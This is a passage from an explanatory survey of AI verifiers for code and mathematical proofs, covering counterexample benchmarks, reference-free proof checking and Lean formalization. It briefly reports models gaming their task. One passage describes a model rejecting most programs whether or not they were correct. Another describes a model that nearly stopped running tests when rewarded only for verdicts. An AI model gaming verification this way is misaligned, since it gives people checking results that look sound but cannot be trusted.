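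Many of the errors in this second set may be easy to trigger, since the small Qwen2.5-7B found counterexamples for 35.0% of the programs and GPT-4o for only 31.7%. But the models still found counterexamples for 24% to 34% of the programs in the hardest group, which had passed the most official tests before failing. Two expert programmers who worked on 20 of the problems found counterexamples for 93.3% of the programs overall.

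The selection also makes REFUTE's comparison between finding counterexamples and solving problems uneven. The 48.7% solving rate is an estimate for whole problems, while the 8.6% counterexample rate covers only submissions that remained after a filter for easy errors. A set of programs with obvious errors could have given the opposite result for the same problems. The comparison supports the claim that finding a counterexample to some incorrect programs is harder than writing a correct one, but not that finding counterexamples is harder in general.

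Requiring a concrete input lowers scores too, because a model can understand an error without being able to trigger it. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try both to break and to repair 216 programs with covert errors:

| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | 37 |
| Not broken | 42 | 75 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model made some of the 42 repairs by recognising a familiar pattern. In C++, for instance, the remainder of a negative number can be negative, so programmers often replace (a − b) % m with (a − b + m) % m. A model that recognises this pattern may make the change without finding an input where a is smaller than b.

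Deng and colleagues measured this loss more directly. They trained a verifier called Arbiter to judge a program, explain any error and produce a failing input, then had three competitive programmers check 400 of its explanations. Among programs that compiled, Arbiter produced a working counterexample for 71.6% of its correct explanations and 10.3% of its incorrect or empty ones. If o3-mini had also produced working counterexamples for 71.6% of its correct explanations, its 8.6% score on REFUTE would mean that it correctly explained the errors in about 12% of the programs. Its rate may well have been lower, since it had no special training in producing inputs, but this loss alone is unlikely to account for so low a score.

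Requiring a counterexample also prevents models from scoring well by guessing. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 87.6% of the programs with covert errors but produced a working counterexample for only 10.9%. On the harder part of another set, it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct programs, so most of its apparent success came from rejecting programs whether or not they were correct.

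Deng and colleagues found that a model almost stopped running tests when they rewarded only correct verdicts on its training programs, about 85% of which were wrong. They therefore gave three-quarters of the reward for an input that made the program fail.

People often fail at this task too. Hort and Moonen's *Codehacks* (2025) covers about a million attempts by Codeforces users to break each other's programs, and roughly two in five succeeded. Those users could choose which programs to attack, whereas the models in REFUTE had to try every program they were given.

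### Newer models

The REFUTE scores are for models from early 2025. Models have since improved greatly on similar tasks, but the later benchmarks use different programs, so they don't show how newer models would do on REFUTE. Xu et al. and Deng et al. both tested models on UOJ-Bench. The table gives the percentage of programs that each model broke with a single answer, without tools or access to the correct program.

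| Model | Tested by | Overt errors | Covert errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Xu and colleagues | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Xu and colleagues | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | Xu and colleagues | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Xu and colleagues | 61.4 | 44.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Deng and colleagues | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Deng and colleagues | 77.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Deng and colleagues | 78.7 | 77.0 |

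gpt-oss-120b scores nearly the same in both studies, which suggests the results are comparable. If anything, Deng and colleagues set a harder task, because they didn't tell the models that every program was wrong.

Some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. For each program with a covert error, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,600 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro about 21,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 more than 50,000. Opus 4.5 therefore probably used little or no extended reasoning. When Shi and colleagues' agent used DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.8% of its targets with reasoning on and 23.8% with reasoning off. But o3-mini already reasoned at length in early 2025, so longer reasoning does not explain all of the improvement.

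GPT-5.5's result does not depend on old programs it might have seen in training. Deng and colleagues also built USACO-Judge, a set of 900 programs, a third of them correct, for problems from 2026 contests. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 92.0% of the incorrect programs and accepted 80.5% of the correct ones.

Xu and colleagues' results also allow a better comparison between breaking and solving, because the models attempted the problems themselves instead of having their ability estimated from ratings. Among programs with covert errors, Gemini 3 Pro broke 59.7% of those whose problem it had solved and 29.7% of the rest. Its overall rate was 44.2%, which implies that it had solved the problem for about 48% of the programs. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were about 19% for solving and 20% for breaking. For both models, the two rates are much closer than in REFUTE, where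 they were 48.7% for solving and 8.6% for breaking.

These results still agree with Sinha and colleagues that a model can write a correct program for a problem yet fail to break an incorrect one. Gemini 3 Pro failed to break 40% of the incorrect programs for problems it had solved. It also broke nearly 30% of the programs for problems it could not solve, so knowing a correct solution wasn't necessary either. The difference between the success rates, 60% and nearly 30%, doesn't measure how much a known solution helps, because the unsolved problems were presumably harder.

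Xu et al., Shi et al. and Deng et al. all withheld the correct program from the models, so their results don't show whether newer models would gain more from reading it than o3-mini did. They do show that running code helps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the base model for Deng et al.'s Arbiter, found counterexamples for 16.1% of the incorrect programs across both benchmarks without tools and 40.6% when it could run its own tests. Training raised this to 62.7%.

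In one case, Arbiter wrote a slow but simple program for the same task and compared its outputs with the candidate's on 100,000 random inputs. It found no differences, checked that the candidate was fast enough, and correctly accepted it. A verifier that can write such a program can make this comparison even when nobody supplies a reference solution, although its own program may also be wrong.

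## Checking when no reference solution exists

Arbiter could write its own program to compare with the candidate's because the task had an obvious slow solution. An open research question has no such solution, since finding any correct answer is the whole difficulty. A reference would also help most on these questions, because the judges in *No Free Labels* gained more from references on questions they had failed, and nobody has solved an open question yet. A model that checks the work of a stronger one is in a similar position. Having the judge write its own reference doesn't solve the problem, because self-written references brought little or no gain on failed questions.

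Checkers of new mathematics also face far more flawed solutions than valid ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and reports a 3% success rate. If 1,000 attempts at such problems produced 30 valid proofs and 970 flawed ones, a verifier that accepted 95% of the valid proofs and rejected 90% of the flawed ones would pass about 29 valid proofs and 97 flawed ones, even though it would do far better than the blind checkers in AdvancedMathBench.

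### Scores with and without a reference

A verifier's score with references is a poor predictor of its score without them. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B judge solutions to 19 hard competition problems. Half of the solutions had the right final answer, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%. The model's precision was 60% without a marking scheme and 92% with one. Rankings can also change, as on Trojan-Bench, where GPT-5-mini was the best of the seven judges in the earlier table when grading blind but fifth with the full context.

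Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the same model to judge proofs. When it judged without a marking scheme, its precision on a separate set of competition proofs rose from 23% to 54%, but on the 19 problems it rose only from 60% to 63%. The model also accepted fewer of the solutions with the right answer, down from 67% to 17%. Some of those solutions may have contained flawed reasoning, but the model seems mainly to have become stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to detect flaws such as missing justifications without getting better at judging the mathematics.

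This suggests a way to assess any substitute for a reference. If the substitute only makes the verifier stricter, the verifier will reject more valid solutions as well as more flawed ones. If it supplies some of the missing information, the verifier should catch more flawed solutions without rejecting more valid ones. Testing this requires problems whose solutions are available to the researchers but not to the verifier. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) provides research problems with unpublished proofs, along with expert referees' reports on AI systems' attempts at them.

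### Using a solution to answer related questions

A correct solution usually contains a method that works on similar problems. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, use this to score solutions that they can't check directly:

1. They collect related questions whose answers are known.
2. A model sees the original problem, the candidate solution and one related question, and tries to answer the related question.
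3. After many attempts, the candidate's score is the share of correct answers.

For the candidate that gave 83 as the number of integers from 1 to 100 divisible by 2 or 3, a related question might be how many integers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 3 or 5. A model that copied the candidate's method would add 20 and 12 to get 32, when the correct answer is 28. But this check would probably miss the error in the candidate that gave 68. That candidate's method is sound, and a model that used it on a new question would have no reason to leave out the number 1 again.

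For their test, Son and colleagues collected 70 research-level problems from mathematics faculty, who also wrote solutions and up to two related questions for each. More than half of the problems went unsolved by any model they tried. Each problem came with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. As an ordinary judge, gpt-oss-120b gave its top score to a correct solution 67.2% of the time. With the related questions, this rose to 76.3%, and its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The judge's scores separated correct from incorrect solutions much less well as the problems got harder, while the scores from related questions continued to separate them.

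The gain was smaller for Qwen3-235B, whose AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. As a judge, it gave above-average scores to 90% of the correct model-written solutions and 53% of the incorrect ones. With the related questions, these shares fell to 52% and at most 14%. If solutions with above-average scores were accepted, the new method would reject nearly half of the correct ones instead of a tenth. The method mostly made Qwen3-235B stricter, whereas it made gpt-oss-120b somewhat better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

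Without a reference solution, the method relies on the answers to related questions, which somebody has to supply. The questions also have to be hard enough that the model needs help with them. On a set of easier contest problems, gpt-oss-20b picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time as an ordinary judge and 85.6% of the time with related questions, probably because it could answer many of them regardless of which solution it was given. Son and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to write related questions and kept those for which three models agreed on the answer. This raised gpt-oss-20b's success rate from 45% to 72% on a set of graduate-level problems, but the evidence is weaker because the correctness labels for those solutions came from a model. The score does not show where a solution goes wrong. The researchers leave problems with no known solution to future work.

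### Rewriting a proof as small claims

Barkallah and colleagues, whose block-by-block checks caught a misapplied lemma in an olympiad proof, use no outside answers. They call their method pseudo-formalization because it borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. Before the block checks, the model compares its rewritten proof with the original and corrects any discrepancies. After these checks, it decides which reported faults are serious enough to count.

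The proof that √12 is irrational shows why this might help. One block would have the premise "12 divides a²" and the conclusion "12 divides a". Isolating the claim makes a checker more likely to notice that it is false. The rewrite does part of what a reference does when it states a lemma's conditions, but the checker still needs the mathematical knowledge to test the claim. The rewriting model may also silently repair the proof, for example by replacing 12 with 3, so that the checker approves an argument the author never made.

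Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with a judge that reads the original proof. On Hard2Verify, both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but using rewritten proofs produced 28% fewer false flags per proof. Versions without the comparison with the original, or without the separate block checks, also beat the ordinary judge, so some of the benefit comes from the rewriting alone. Fewer false flags don't guarantee that fewer valid proofs are rejected, because a single false flag is enough to reject a proof. When judging whole proofs, the method caught more of the flawed ones but was not consistently more precise.

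Research papers were much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors. They also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that were never disclosed, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors with the rewritten proofs and 54% with the originals, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of the reports were right in each case. Only three of the proofs were correct, too few to show how often the method rejects valid research.

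### Rejecting a proof after one reported error

A model may detect an error on one reading and miss it on the next. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports an error. If a single check catches an error with probability q, at least one of n independent checks catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.3 and nine checks, this probability is 96%, compared with about 10% for a majority vote.

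False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 2% of the time, at least one of nine checks will reject it about 17% of the time. The formula also overestimates the chance of catching an error, because repeated checks by one model aren't independent. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, q is close to 0 and more checks won't help.

To make the checks less repetitive, Huang and colleagues have the model check the whole proof, then focus on each half and each quarter, stopping as soon as it reports an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

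They then reviewed some of the rejected proofs that human graders had marked as correct:

| Model | Serious error or gap that the graders missed | Minor fault | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

By this count, half of GPT-5-mini's apparent mistakes were justified, so the method did less harm than the acceptance rates suggest. Nearly all of Qwen's rejections were baseless. The same rule therefore made the capable model more thorough but only made the weak one more likely to reject solutions. Huang and colleagues made these judgments themselves, but Nie and colleagues found similar labelling errors when they re-examined Hard2Verify, where they changed five of the 42 solutions labelled valid to invalid.

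Nie and colleagues also tested the plain version of the rule, with 16 readings of the whole solution, on attempts at First Proof research problems. It rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini. This can be a serious drawback in research, because a mathematician who has waited years for a proof might prefer reading some invalid ones to missing a valid one.

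### Deciding what experts should read

OSVerify, a verifier from Nie and colleagues, filters candidate solutions for human experts. It is designed to reject as many flawed solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects below a fixed limit. Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification.

OSVerify searches for possible errors in the whole solution and in progressively smaller pieces of it. A validator then considers each proposed error 16 times with the full solution in view. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm from the search therefore leads to rejection only if the validator also confirms it.

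The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. "Voting" means judging the whole solution 16 times and rejecting it if enough verdicts are negative.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

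Because the limit on false rejections is the same for each method, a greater tendency to reject solutions can't explain the gains over voting. More computation doesn't explain them either, since increasing the votes from 16 to 64 barely changed the results. The model already had some of the knowledge it needed, and examining one proposed error at a time made better use of it. The trained validator also benefited indirectly from references, because Nie and colleagues used reference solutions to decide which proposed errors in the training data were substantial, then trained the model to reach the same verdicts without them. Leaving out this use of references lowered the score on First Proof problems only slightly, from 62.3 to 60.0.

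The saving in experts' time depends on how rare valid solutions are. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of solutions that experts read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

With p = 3% and 95% of valid solutions accepted, the rates for First Proof problems imply that experts would do about 23 readings with voting and 15 with OSVerify, compared with 33 if they read everything. OSVerify cuts the reading by more than half, but most solutions that reach the experts are still wrong.

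These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test solutions themselves. The First Proof set has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows one false rejection. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions at all. A new area of research may not have a comparable set of valid solutions for setting a threshold.

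With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results survived correction, so a filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have rejected 11 sound results. OSVerify also helped another AI system prove three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of proposed links between number theory and other fields. OSVerify rejected failed attempts and passed the final proofs, which experts then confirmed.

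### Formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't need a reference solution or a limit on false alarms. It checks unfamiliar methods the same way as familiar ones, and it doesn't have to supply missing knowledge, because the author must fill every gap before the proof will pass.

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks such as QEDBench measure an ability that mathematicians will soon stop needing. Once there is a formal statement, Lean can check the proof, so people only need to check that the statement expresses what its author meant. For example, suppose a candidate answers that the smallest value of (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x) for positive x and y is 8. Someone might formalise this as "for all positive x and y, the product is at least 8", which is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But the candidate's answer is wrong, because the smallest value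 is 9. The formal statement leaves out the claim that the product can equal 8.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur when models translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. With a tool-using agent, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but two judge models agreed that only 57.7% were faithful. The judges matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases, and they mostly erred by rejecting faithful translations. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations.

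A reference can help with this check too, but *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) notes that automatic comparisons with a reference statement reject some correct translations because they are formulated differently. Sometimes there is no clear original to compare with. An AI system solved Erdős problem 728 and produced a Lean proof, but the problem's published wording was vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear.

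For famous problems, a formal statement may exist before anyone offers a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how other people rebuilt the proof and ran it through several independently written checkers. Within a day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. The library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so they could confirm that the proof established exactly that, with no need for a reference solution or a readable account of the argument.

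Lean can't confirm a valid proof that nobody has managed to formalise, which is its equivalent of rejecting a correct solution. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries don't cover much of modern research and that formalising a result can take experts months or years. That obstacle is shrinking quickly. According to Fukui, Claude took eleven days in 2026 to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was more than 13 million lines long.

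Formalisation can also locate an error that no reader has found. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it probably contained a subtle mistake, but didn't look for one and suggested formalising the argument instead. Fukui did this with AI coding agents, and Lean accepted the reductions one by one. The last step required a claim that the paper had not proved, and the whole argument depended on that claim.
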